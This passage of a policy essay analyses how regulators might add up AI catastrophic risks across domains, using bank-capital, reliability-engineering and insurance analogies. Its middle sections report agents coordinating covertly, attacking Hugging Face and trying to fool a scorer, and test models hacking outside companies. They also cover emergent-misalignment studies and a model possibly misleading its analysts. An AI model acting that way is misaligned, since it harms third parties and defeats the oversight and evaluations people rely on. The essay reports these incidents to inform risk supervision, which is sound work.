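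AI risks could follow the same pattern. A regulator could add the deaths from an engineered virus to the deaths from a cyberattack on hospitals. The money lost to the cyberattack would need a separate limit, as critical assets do, and so would agents' actions outside their authorised scope.

### Why the number of domains matters

When each risk category has its own limit, adding categories raises the total risk allowed. Suppose a regulator allows one expected death a year in each of METR's four risk categories, or four in total. If the regulator then splits weapons of mass destruction into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, there are seven categories, and the rule allows seven expected deaths a year. A developer whose models cause 0.9 expected deaths a year from chemical weapons and 0.9 from biological weapons would break the first rule but comply with the second.

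Adding a domain that nobody had regulated before still raises the sum of the limits, but it makes the rule as a whole stricter because it restricts a risk that previously had no limit.

METR's template, for example, treats chemical and biological weapons as one tier but divides loss of control into two, one for models that can automate AI research and another for models that could sabotage their developer's safety work. Under the code, developers assess four specified risks and any other systemic risks they identify. Whoever lists the risks therefore partly decides how strict the rule is.

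If all the limits share a unit, a regulator can fix the total at, say, four expected deaths and lower the existing limits whenever it adds a category. It can't do this if one limit is in deaths and another in dollars, because there is no total to hold constant.

A regulator might try to avoid the problem by expressing each risk as a fraction of its own limit and requiring the fractions to sum to no more than 1, but its choice of limits would still set an exchange rate between kinds of loss, perhaps without the regulator meaning to. Suppose the limits are two expected deaths and $40 million of expected damage a year. A developer at half of each limit would just pass. One expected death would count the same as $20 million of expected damage, because each uses up half of the allowance.

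The regulator can add probabilities without any unit of severity. Suppose each domain defines catastrophe in its own way and limits the chance of one to 1 in 10,000 per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then at most 4 in 10,000 across four domains and 10 in 10,000 across ten, however closely the risks are correlated. This total counts every catastrophe equally, whatever its size or kind.

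### The example developer's total

The developer in the earlier example has one expected death a year from biological attack, $20 million a year in expected cyber damage, and 40 incidents a year in which agents exceed their authorised scope. Let *v* be the value of a death and *a* the value of an average agent incident, both in millions of dollars. The yearly total, in millions, is then:

Total = *v* + 20 + 40*a*

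Biological risk ranks above cyber risk only if *v* is more than 20. People who value a death at $5 million and people who value it at $15 million will therefore agree that cyber risk is larger, but disagree about the total. Ranking the two risks requires knowing only whether the value is above $20 million, while adding them requires the value itself. This comparison uses yearly averages, so it gives no extra weight to the biological attack killing 10,000 people at once.

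The agent incidents cannot be ranked against the other two risks because nobody has a defensible figure for the loss per incident. At $1,000 each, they would total $40,000 a year, which is negligible beside the other two, while at $1 million each they would total $40 million and be the largest risk.

### Comparisons that hold without an agreed rate

Some comparisons are valid whatever the exchange rates are. One model dominates another if it is no worse in any domain and better in at least one. The table compares the developer's current model, A, with two hypothetical models the developer could release instead.

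| Model | Expected deaths a year | Expected cyber damage a year | Agent incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $20 million | 40 |
| B | 0.8 | $20 million | 30 |
| C | 0.5 | $26 million | 40 |

Model B dominates model A, and no exchange rate can reverse this. A's total minus B's is 0.2*v* + 10*a*, which is positive for any positive values of *v* and *a*. The same holds with any number of domains, because every term in the difference is zero or in B's favour.

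Dominance requires only an ordering within each domain, so it works even with tiers such as "high" and "critical". But the ordering has to reflect the amount of harm. If B's 30 agent incidents were more serious than A's 40, the smaller count would be misleading and B might not dominate.

For some purposes, the code lets developers treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model on a particular systemic risk. If a new model were at least as safe as the reference model on every risk, it would be at least as safe overall, and the developer could show this without a common unit. But "similarly safe" is weaker than "at least as safe", so slightly worse results on several risks could add up. The developer would also need a separate argument that the reference model's overall risk was acceptable, because this method only compares the two models. If the reference model stayed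 on the market, the risks of both models would count.

Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of domains grows. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, one of two models would dominate the other half the time with two domains, but only one time in eight with four. In practice the comparisons are not independent, because a more capable model is often more dangerous in several domains at once. An older, weaker model will therefore often dominate its successor. That result is correct about risk but leaves out any benefits of the successor.

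When neither model dominates, a range of exchange rates may still be enough to show which is safer. Model C would cause 0.5 fewer expected deaths than A each year but $6 million more in cyber damage, so it is safer only if a death counts for more than $12 million. Someone who considers every value from $5 million to $15 million reasonable cannot say which of the two is safer. Compared with B, Model C would cause 0.3 fewer expected deaths, worth at most $4.5 million in that range, but $6 million more in cyber damage and ten more agent incidents. B is therefore safer across the whole range, and we can conclude this without pricing the agent incidents if we agree that they are not beneficial.

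A developer could use the same method to justify its overall risk to a regulator. The total is a weighted sum, so it is highest when every exchange rate is at the top of its range and lowest when every rate is at the bottom, and the developer only has to check those two cases. Suppose the regulator would accept a total of $40 million a year for model A. If a death is valued at $5 million to $15 million, the biological and cyber risks together total $25 million to $35 million, which leaves $5 million to $15 million for the 40 agent incidents. The total is then acceptable at every value of a death in that range if the average incident does less than $125,000 of harm, and unacceptable at every value if it does more than $375,000. Deciding whether the average harm is below the first figure or above the second is easier than agreeing on its exact dollar value.

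The method's results depend on who sets the range. A narrow range settles more questions but leaves out people whose values fall outside it. If the range for a death were $1 million to $50 million, model A's biological and cyber risks would total between $21 million and $70 million, and the developer could no longer show that it met the $40 million limit, even with no agent incidents.

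## Diversification credit when AI failures share a cause

The example developer's yearly averages, one expected death and $20 million of cyber damage, are the same whether the biological attack and the cyberattack always happen in the same year or never do. The overlap affects only the losses in the worst years, which capital requirements exist to cover. An AI developer could claim a diversification credit, as banks did, by arguing that disasters in different domains rarely happen together.

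To set the credit, a supervisor needs to estimate how often failures in different domains coincide, then decide how far to lower the requirement as a result. Only the second step requires a common scale of loss.

Suppose a developer faces a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $100 million, and a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people. If the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Calculating this doesn't require pricing a death. Under a rule that covers 99.9% of years, the developer has to cover only the larger loss, so its diversification credit, the reduction from covering both, equals the smaller loss.

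| Value of a death | Both losses added | Requirement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $110 million | $100 million | 9% |
| $5 million | $150 million | $100 million | 33% |
| $10 million | $200 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $15 million | $250 million | $150 million | 40% |

The credit varies from 9% to 50% across the rows, even though the chance of coincidence is the same in each. If the events always happened together, the credit would be zero at any value of a death, because the developer would have to cover both in full. Evidence about coincidence can therefore justify refusing a credit but cannot determine the size of one.

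### The common-cause model

Reliability engineers have long dealt with coincident failures, for example in nuclear plants, where several pumps back each other up. One of their simplest tools is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those that affect that component alone and those with a common cause that disables every component, such as a flood or a design fault. Beta is the fraction of failures that have a common cause.

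Suppose three safeguards each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. If instead 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail (a beta of 10%), each has a 9-in-1,000 chance of failing independently and a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing along with the others. The chance that all three fail is then 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 1,000.

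Nearly all of the roughly 1 in 1,000 chance that the safeguards all fail comes from the common cause, so a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely reduce it. Halving beta would cut it to about 1 in 2,000. If the safeguards were independent, a fourth would cut the chance that they all fail to 1 in 100 million.

The same arithmetic applies to domains. If two independent risks each have a 1-in-100 yearly chance of costing $100 million, a 99.9% rule requires only $100 million for both. If beta, the share of failures with a common cause, is 10%, both losses occur in the same year about 1.08 times per 1,000 years. That is just over the rule's limit of 1, so the requirement rises to $200 million. The diversification credit disappears once beta exceeds about 9%.

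Engineers can estimate beta for pumps from records of past failures, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues list modelling interdependent risks among the problems on which experts lack consensus. The beta-factor model is also crude, because a real common cause may disable some safeguards and leave others working, but using it draws attention to what the domains have in common.

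### One set of weights

A general-purpose model uses the same weights, the numbers learned in training, to answer a question about viruses and to write code, so a fault in the weights can affect its behaviour in several domains.

Betley and colleagues found that further training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a replication with Llama-3.3-70B. After further training on risky financial data, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two ways of adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised the honesty score above its original level.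 A repair can thus spread through shared weights as a fault does, though here the repair was only partial.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow training spread unevenly across test questions, and that the model's internal activity before training partly predicted where it would appear. Beta for faults of this kind therefore seems to be well above zero and below one. The experiments cannot give a value for it, because the researchers caused the fault deliberately and scored answers to test questions, not harm.

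Theft of the weights would be a more complete common cause. A developer's monitoring, account bans and filters work only when users go through its servers. A thief with a copy would avoid them all at once, in every domain, and could train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer could not recall the copy.

Even without theft, safeguards could fail in several domains at once, because a developer may rely on one system for all of them. If the same training teaches a model to refuse both biological and cyber requests, a general way around that training could work for both. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, warns that a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems at other companies before any single company has finished its review.

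### Using one model to check another

A developer might try to make its safeguards independent by having a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

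| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, after allowing for the models' accuracy and, on HuggingFace, their architecture and size. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

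People would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how similar their errors are but not how often they err together, and it is not an estimate of beta.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the models' correlation at 0.78.

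Correlated errors weaken a vote among models. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority on more than 99% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given.

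A model that grades another may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company. These tests measured knowledge, and results may differ for monitoring dangerous behaviour. But a developer that counts a second model as an independent safeguard should have to show that it catches failures that the first one misses.

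### Hundreds of copies acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board in a shared software repository. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

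More than 90% of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then climbed rapidly.

The agents' failures had several causes in common. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They all used the same repository. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and METR concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

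The agents on the board also shared a mistaken belief, which they got from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym. They thought an automated scorer would check their records for cheating, but OpenAI used no such check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, and could have had a perfect score by submitting them. Much of their later effort, including the attack, went into trying to fool the scorer.

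A model that treats incidents as independent would miss an event like this. The example developer averages 40 incidents a year in which agents exceed their authorised scope. If the yearly count followed a Poisson distribution, which most banks used for their own losses, a year with 60 or more would occur about once in 500 years. But 700 agents joined a single attack over a few days. Whether to record that as one incident or 700 is a separate problem, and the Poisson model is wrong in both cases.

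METR's staff had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They could not rule out that it had misled them, so the counts are approximate. The agents were also recruiting and assigning work to each other, so it is hard to tell how much of their common behaviour came from having the same weights. The attack was purely a cyber incident, so it shows that many copies can fail together within a domain but is only indirect evidence that biological and cyber failures would coincide.

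### One contractor and four developers

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later review that found four cases, all in tests built by the same company. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs.

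Other developers had the same problem with the same contractor. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes the incident at Meta to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) names Irregular as the company that inadvertently gave the model internet access. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular. This seems to be separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own experiments and involved an agent exploiting an unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. The fourth developer was Google, which confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test conducted by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI.

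Irregular said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions, as CyberScoop reported, and that the incidents were not sandbox escapes. The press accounts don't make clear whether one error caused all of them or Irregular made several similar ones. Either way, a supervisor who gave each developer a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an incident, and assumed independence, would have put the chance of all four having one in the same year at 1 in 100 million.

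The incidents are mainly relevant to adding risks across companies, because they all occurred in one domain. A developer could diversify its own risks perfectly and still fail at the same time as its competitors.

### The case for some credit

A safeguard failure causes harm only if somebody exploits it and defences outside the model don't stop them. The people who want to release a virus are mostly different from those who want to extort hospitals. The defences also differ, since laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA help to prevent a biological attack but not ransomware, which software patches help to prevent. These differences should make harms coincide less often than the safeguard failures that allow them.

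To see how much difference this makes, suppose the example developer's safeguards have a 1-in-10 chance each year of collapsing in every domain at once, and that neither attack can happen unless they do. Suppose also that after a collapse, the chance of a biological attack that year is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a major cyberattack is 1 in 10, independently of each other. The overall chances are then 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, as in the original example.

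Both attacks happen in one year in 100,000. That is ten times as often as if they were independent, but only a tenth as often as if every biological attack came with a cyberattack. So a regulator can still justify some diversification credit even when a safeguard failure affects every domain, as long as the outside conditions are independent.

There are three reasons to doubt that they are. First, in a loss of control, the attacker would be the model itself, so there would be no separate groups of people to rely on. Second, defenders increasingly use AI too, and a hospital, a bank and a DNA screening company that all depend on the same model share its faults. Third, the calculation covers a single year. If the collapse came from theft of the weights, and the annual chances stayed the same, there would be a 65% chance of at least one major cyberattack in the following ten years, so a decade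 that included a biological attack would probably include a cyberattack as well.

The credit may also be too small to be worth arguing over. Suppose a rule requires the developer to cover its losses in all but one year in 20,000, which is strict enough to include the biological attack. At $5 million to $15 million per death, the attack's 10,000 deaths would count as $50 billion to $150 billion. The cyberattack costs $2 billion. Under this kind of rule, a credit for combining two risks can never exceed the smaller charge, because the developer must cover at least the larger one. Here the credit is at most $2 billion, which is between 1% and 4% of the sum of the two charges. A credit matters much more when the charges are of similar size.

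### What a supervisor should do by default

Basel II's default of simply adding risk estimates together suits AI better than it suited banks. Banks had loss records they could use to estimate correlations. AI developers have less data, and the evidence so far is that AI failures cluster.

Simple addition also has the practical advantage of working without a common scale. A supervisor can "add" requirements in different units by enforcing each one in full and letting none offset another. If the rule limits biological risk in deaths and cyber risk in dollars, the supervisor can enforce both limits without putting a dollar value on a death. Any diversification credit would require that value, as would the trade-off that some risk standards call "globally at least equivalent", which Ziosi and colleagues describe as accepting a risk in one place because of an equal or greater reduction elsewhere.

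Full enforcement would still miss some risk, because the requirement for a single domain may itself assume that its safeguards are independent. In the three-safeguard example, that assumption understated the risk a thousandfold. A supervisor can correct this within the domain by requiring developers to estimate beta. Testers who find a weakness in one safeguard could try it on the others and record how often it works. If 30 of 100 weaknesses also worked on the others, a beta of 10% would look too low. The estimate is rough, because the weaknesses testers find may differ from those attackers use, but it doesn't require a unit of loss. Testers could run the same check across domains.

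A concentration surcharge would go further by requiring more than the sum when many risks depend on one component, such as a contractor that several developers use. One good reason for a surcharge is that simultaneous disasters can do more harm than the same disasters apart, for example if a cyberattack closes hospitals during an epidemic. Another is that each developer has little reason to consider the harm its supplier could cause through competitors. Mehta similarly proposes heavier safety buffers for developers whose failure would affect the whole sector, modelled on the extra requirements for the largest banks.

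A supervisor could impose a surcharge by tightening every domain's limit by the same percentage, without converting losses to a common scale, but would have no way to calculate whether that percentage should be 10% or 50%. A badly designed surcharge might also reward nominal diversity, such as switching to another company's model, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest would remove only a small part of the shared error. A developer that hired four testing contractors to avoid the surcharge would give four companies access to its models, creating more places where something could leak or go wrong.

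A reasonable default would therefore be to enforce every domain's requirement in full and make any developer that wants a diversification credit prove that it is justified. A surcharge makes most sense where one identifiable supplier or system serves several developers, and the supervisor should present its size as a policy choice. The supervisor could lower the surcharge when tests show that failures do not carry over, but not because of the number of suppliers alone.

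## Charges in proportion to risk

A developer that is well within the limit for every domain has no reason under the rules to reduce its risk further, whereas a bank does, because the capital it needs rises with every risky loan it makes.

The Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, publishes the Basel Committee's rules for calculating this capital. Under the simpler of the two methods for loans, a bank multiplies each exposure, which is roughly the amount it could lose, by a standard risk weight. The sum is its risk-weighted assets. A separate BIS chapter sets the basic minimum capital at 8% of that total.

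| Borrower's credit rating | Exposure | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | $10 million | 20% | $2 million | $160,000 |
| BBB | $10 million | 75% | $7.5 million | $600,000 |
| B | $10 million | 150% | $15 million | $1.2 million |

Moving a $1 million loan from the B-rated company to the AA-rated one reduces the capital requirement by $104,000. The bank still owns its capital, but using it to fund loans costs more than borrowing because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the difference is 10 percentage points a year, the riskier loan costs the bank an extra $10,400 a year. Even a bank with plenty of spare capital has a reason to care about the requirement, because each loan uses capital that could have supported another.

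### Why the charge needs a ratio scale

Credit ratings are themselves ordinal. AA is safer than BBB, but the letters don't imply that a BBB loan should need 3.75 times as much capital. The Committee could attach numbers to the letters because decades of records show how often companies with each rating default, and lenders lose money when they do.

Nobody has such records for AI severity tiers, so a charge based on tier numbers depends on how the tiers are numbered, as sums of tiers do. If a developer pays $10 million times its tier number, moving from tier 3 to the top tier adds $10 million to the charge if the top tier is numbered 4, and $70 million if it is numbered 10. Charging twice as much for twice the risk has no meaning here, because the tiers don't define what twice the risk is.

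A developer also pays the same charge anywhere within a tier, so halving the chance of an attack saves it nothing if it stays in tier 3. The schedule gives it a reason to reduce risk only near a boundary, and the strength of that reason depends on how the tiers are numbered.

A ratio scale solves this problem even if the unit isn't money. A regulator could charge a fixed sum per expected death, and every reduction in expected deaths would then save the developer money. But the size of the sum matters too. Suppose a developer's models cause $20 million of expected cyber damage a year, and a $6 million safeguard would halve it. If the yearly fee equals the expected damage, the safeguard saves $10 million in fees in its first year and is worth buying. If the fee is 10% of the damage, the safeguard saves only $1 million, and the developer may well not buy it. Economists call a charge equal to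 the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax. To set one for deaths, a regulator needs a dollar value for a death.

### Fees set by an expert survey

Lawsuits already make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. But a company's liability is effectively capped at what it can pay, as an article in Lawfare explains, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

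Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that any developer training a model above a certain size pay the government an indemnity fee for each training run, before anything goes wrong. The fee would depend on how bad various disasters would be, as estimated by a government agency such as the US Department of Homeland Security, and how likely they are, as estimated by a regular survey of experts.

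Suppose the survey result is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a training run leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the agency values a death at $10 million, the attack counts as a $100 billion loss and the fee for that scenario is $10 million. At $5 million per death, the fee is $5 million. The fee is therefore based on a true unit of loss, but the proposal leaves the agency to set the dollar value of a death and gives no method for choosing it.

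Most of the design concerns the probabilities. The experts would include the developers, who know the most but have a reason to understate the risk. Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. This works only if most other respondents are honest too, so independent experts would have to outnumber the developers. The government could also ignore a developer's estimates when calculating that developer's fee.

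The method rewards honest estimates, but these can still be inaccurate. Experts could sincerely agree on a figure that is ten times too low, and there are no past catastrophes to check it against. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The survey's wording is also a problem. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the number of training operations adjusted for the algorithm's efficiency. The sample question is how likely a disaster is for "an AI trained on compute x". If experts consider only compute, two developers with equal compute pay the same fee even if one has far better safeguards. Trout criticises the US nuclear programme for a similar flaw. It set indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so the fees gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen the plant's size. Individual fees, which the proposal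 also mentions, would avoid this if experts assessed each developer's safeguards separately.

### Insurance against named catastrophes

A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), covers disasters that insurers could still pay for. It proposes making developers liable up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to buy insurance. Trout developed the idea in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). By then Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

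The 2025 paper argues against requiring many companies to buy modest cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if they could and wait for claims data before pricing the rest carefully. Trout prefers requiring a few leading developers to each buy about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes from a highly rated insurer. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance company that they own.

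Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if developers don't. A mutual returns its surplus to its members and can draw on their engineers. Because members share the losses, they also have a reason to watch each other.

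The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of its payouts. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit a year. If that rate applied to $2 billion of cover, the annual premium would be $120 million to $200 million, compared with $1 million to $10 million at typical cyber insurance rates of 0.05% to 0.5%.

The unit is money, but it measures the insurer's loss rather than society's. At $10 million a death, 200 deaths use up a $2 billion limit. An attack that kills 10,000 people costs the insurer no more than one that kills 200, so making the larger attack less deadly may not reduce the premium. Trout argues that beyond a certain level of damage, companies probably stop responding to its size anyway. That may be true of how hard a company works on safety in general, but it doesn't help a company choose between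 preventing small disasters and large ones.

Harm also affects the premium only if it becomes a legal claim. Trout notes that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying evidence of negligence, and that courts struggle with harms that are diffuse or hard to trace. Most of the example developer's 40 agent incidents would probably never lead to a claim.

Insurers have had some success pricing unfamiliar risks. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premium income that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks. When they can't judge how careful a developer is, they may have to price by cruder measures, such as the size of its business. Trout argues that such prices still discourage companies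 from doing too much of a dangerous activity, even if they don't encourage more care.

Insurers also influence companies by means other than prices. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers and inspects the plants regularly. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI developer that lacked particular safeguards, and it would not need a scale of loss to do so.

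Financial markets could take on some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high yield but lose money if a predefined disaster happens. Investors who saw a 1% yearly chance of losing everything would want at least $1 million a year extra on a $100 million bond. That extra return would rise with the probability of the disaster, but somebody has to set the size of the bond in advance, and it need not reflect the harm the disaster would cause.

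### Buffers of compute, hours and scores

Mehta proposes a system closer to bank capital requirements, with three measures for models that developers use internally. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is training compute multiplied by the model's autonomy, relative to the most autonomous system so far, and by its reach, relative to the most widely deployed system. Both factors range from 0 to 1. Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) is the time experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with less weight given to testers who are less independent or have less access. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) rates, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

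Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, with illustrative thresholds:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR, best estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| ECAR, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 1,680 hours, after weighting | 588 | 1,000 |
| ARS | score on a standard set of tests | 0.62 | 0.75 |

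The rules use the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in the top tier. Its developer had disclosed only part of what the model could do, which widened the range for autonomy. Secrecy can therefore put a model in a higher tier, which gives developers a useful incentive to disclose more and requires no unit of loss.

None of the three measures is a loss. ECAR has a true zero, so one model's ECAR can be twice another's, but nobody has shown that the first model would do twice the harm. Mehta calls ECAR an estimate, like a bank's risk-weighted assets, but a bank can compare its estimates with the money it later loses.

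The requirements also stop being proportional to risk at the last step. Mehta says riskier models should have "proportionally larger buffers", but the worked example compares each measure with a threshold and ends with a list of controls. Model X can no longer write to a system that feeds the company's products, can't gain new users and must undergo independent testing. A model with ten times Model X's ECAR would be in the same top tier.

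Because autonomy is measured relative to the most autonomous system, a model's score can fall even if the model does not change. If a new system were twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy factor would halve, its cautious ECAR would fall to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the top tier. Mehta considers this re-anchoring an advantage, and separately proposes tightening controls when the whole industry advances quickly, which might offset the fall. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a similar effect when developers measure risk against a shifting baseline, because absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone noticing.

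The testing measure gives developers better incentives. Model X needs 412 more weighted hours, which its developer could get from 412 hours of fully independent testing with complete access or about 1,370 hours of testing by its own staff. But hours measure effort, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer.

Mehta also takes seriously the objection that the scheme could give false assurance by borrowing the look of bank regulation without the conditions that make it work. For example, AI has no balance sheet to audit and no central bank to step in after a failure. Mehta replies that the measures are a first attempt, to be tested and corrected in pilot exercises.

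### A reserve against revenue

Chatwell, a former bank trader, suggested in an online forum that developers should hold capital against the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In an illustrative three-tier version, a developer would reserve a share of its revenue from each model: 1% to 3% for a narrow model with largely verified outputs, 5% to 10% for a general model that had passed outside audits, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could check.

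A company earning $10 billion from a model would need a reserve of $500 million to $1 billion in the middle tier and at least $2 billion in the top one. These amounts are based on sales, and the tiers only rank risk. If the company raised its prices by 10% and kept its customers, its reserve would rise by 10%, though the danger would not change. If it gave the model away, it would need no reserve.

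A reader objected that people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction, not financial loss. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that policymakers can control money and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand". This is a reasonable argument for using money as the penalty, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should depend on sales.

### Simpler charges

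Governments could charge for something easier to measure than risk, such as compute. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $100 million. The charge would discourage large runs, but a developer would save nothing by improving its safeguards. Unless the regulator adjusted for efficiency, the developer would also pay less if it found ways to get the same dangerous abilities from less compute. And a charge proportional to compute would be proportional to risk only if doubling compute doubled the risk, for which there is no good evidence.

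The US oil industry pays a fixed tax per barrel into a fund for spills. Trout argues that such funds do nothing to make companies more careful and make sense only alongside strict regulation. The EU's duties for the most capable models have a similar problem. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, on a literal reading, the AI Act would cover any of the most advanced models even if near-perfect guardrails made it safe, and argues that a model should also have to pose an actual systemic risk to be covered.

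A charge on revenue at least grows with use, and a widely used model has more chances to do harm. But the charge falls most heavily on valuable, safe uses, and it rewards developers who release dangerous models for free.

Another possibility is a flat requirement. Banks have one, the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. US rules in the eCFR set it at 4% of assets, with a supplementary ratio of 3% for larger banks. Suppose a bank has $100 million in government bonds with a risk weight of zero. The risk-based rule requires no capital, but the leverage ratio requires $4 million. The bank can then swap half its bonds for company loans with a 100% weight without needing any more capital, because 8% of $50 million is also $4 million. (This ignores differences in which capital counts towards each rule.)

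The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that leverage rules increasingly require more capital than risk-based ones. Some critics object that this breaks the link between capital and risk. Since 2025, US regulators have changed the leverage requirements for community banks and the largest banks.

A flat rule for AI might require every leading developer to hold $1 billion. The burden would be heaviest for small companies. Careful and careless developers would hold the same amount, so a developer that met the requirement could take more risk at no extra cost. The rule would still have some value as a minimum, because it would leave some money for victims and wouldn't depend on a risk estimate that developers could manipulate.

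A separate charge for each domain keeps more of the incentive to reduce risk. A regulator could charge $1 million per expected death and 10% of expected cyber damage, and every reduction in either would save the developer money. But like limits expressed as fractions, these charges set an exchange rate between harms. One expected death counts the same as $10 million of expected cyber damage, since each costs the developer $1 million. Developers would follow that rate when deciding where to spend, unless the regulator required separate reserves that each cover one kind of harm.

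Separate charges also fail in domains without a good measure of risk. A charge of $10,000 per agent incident would be the same however serious the incident was, and the developer could save money by looking less hard for incidents.

### What "proportionate" means in the AI Act

Article 56(2)(d) of the EU AI Act requires measures in codes of practice for assessing and managing systemic risks to be "proportionate to the risks" and to take account of their severity and probability. It sets no ratio between measures and risk. The Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, as Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* shows beside the text. The definition doesn't specify multiplying the two, which would require a unit of severity.

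"Proportionate" has several meanings that don't require a common scale of loss. It could mean that a greater risk never leads to lighter duties, which requires only a ranking. It could mean that each measure suits its particular risk, so that tests for biological misuse involve biologists. Or it could mean that a duty is no heavier than necessary. A regulator can check this by comparing measures that reduce the same risk by the same amount and choosing the least burdensome, without comparing deaths with dollars.

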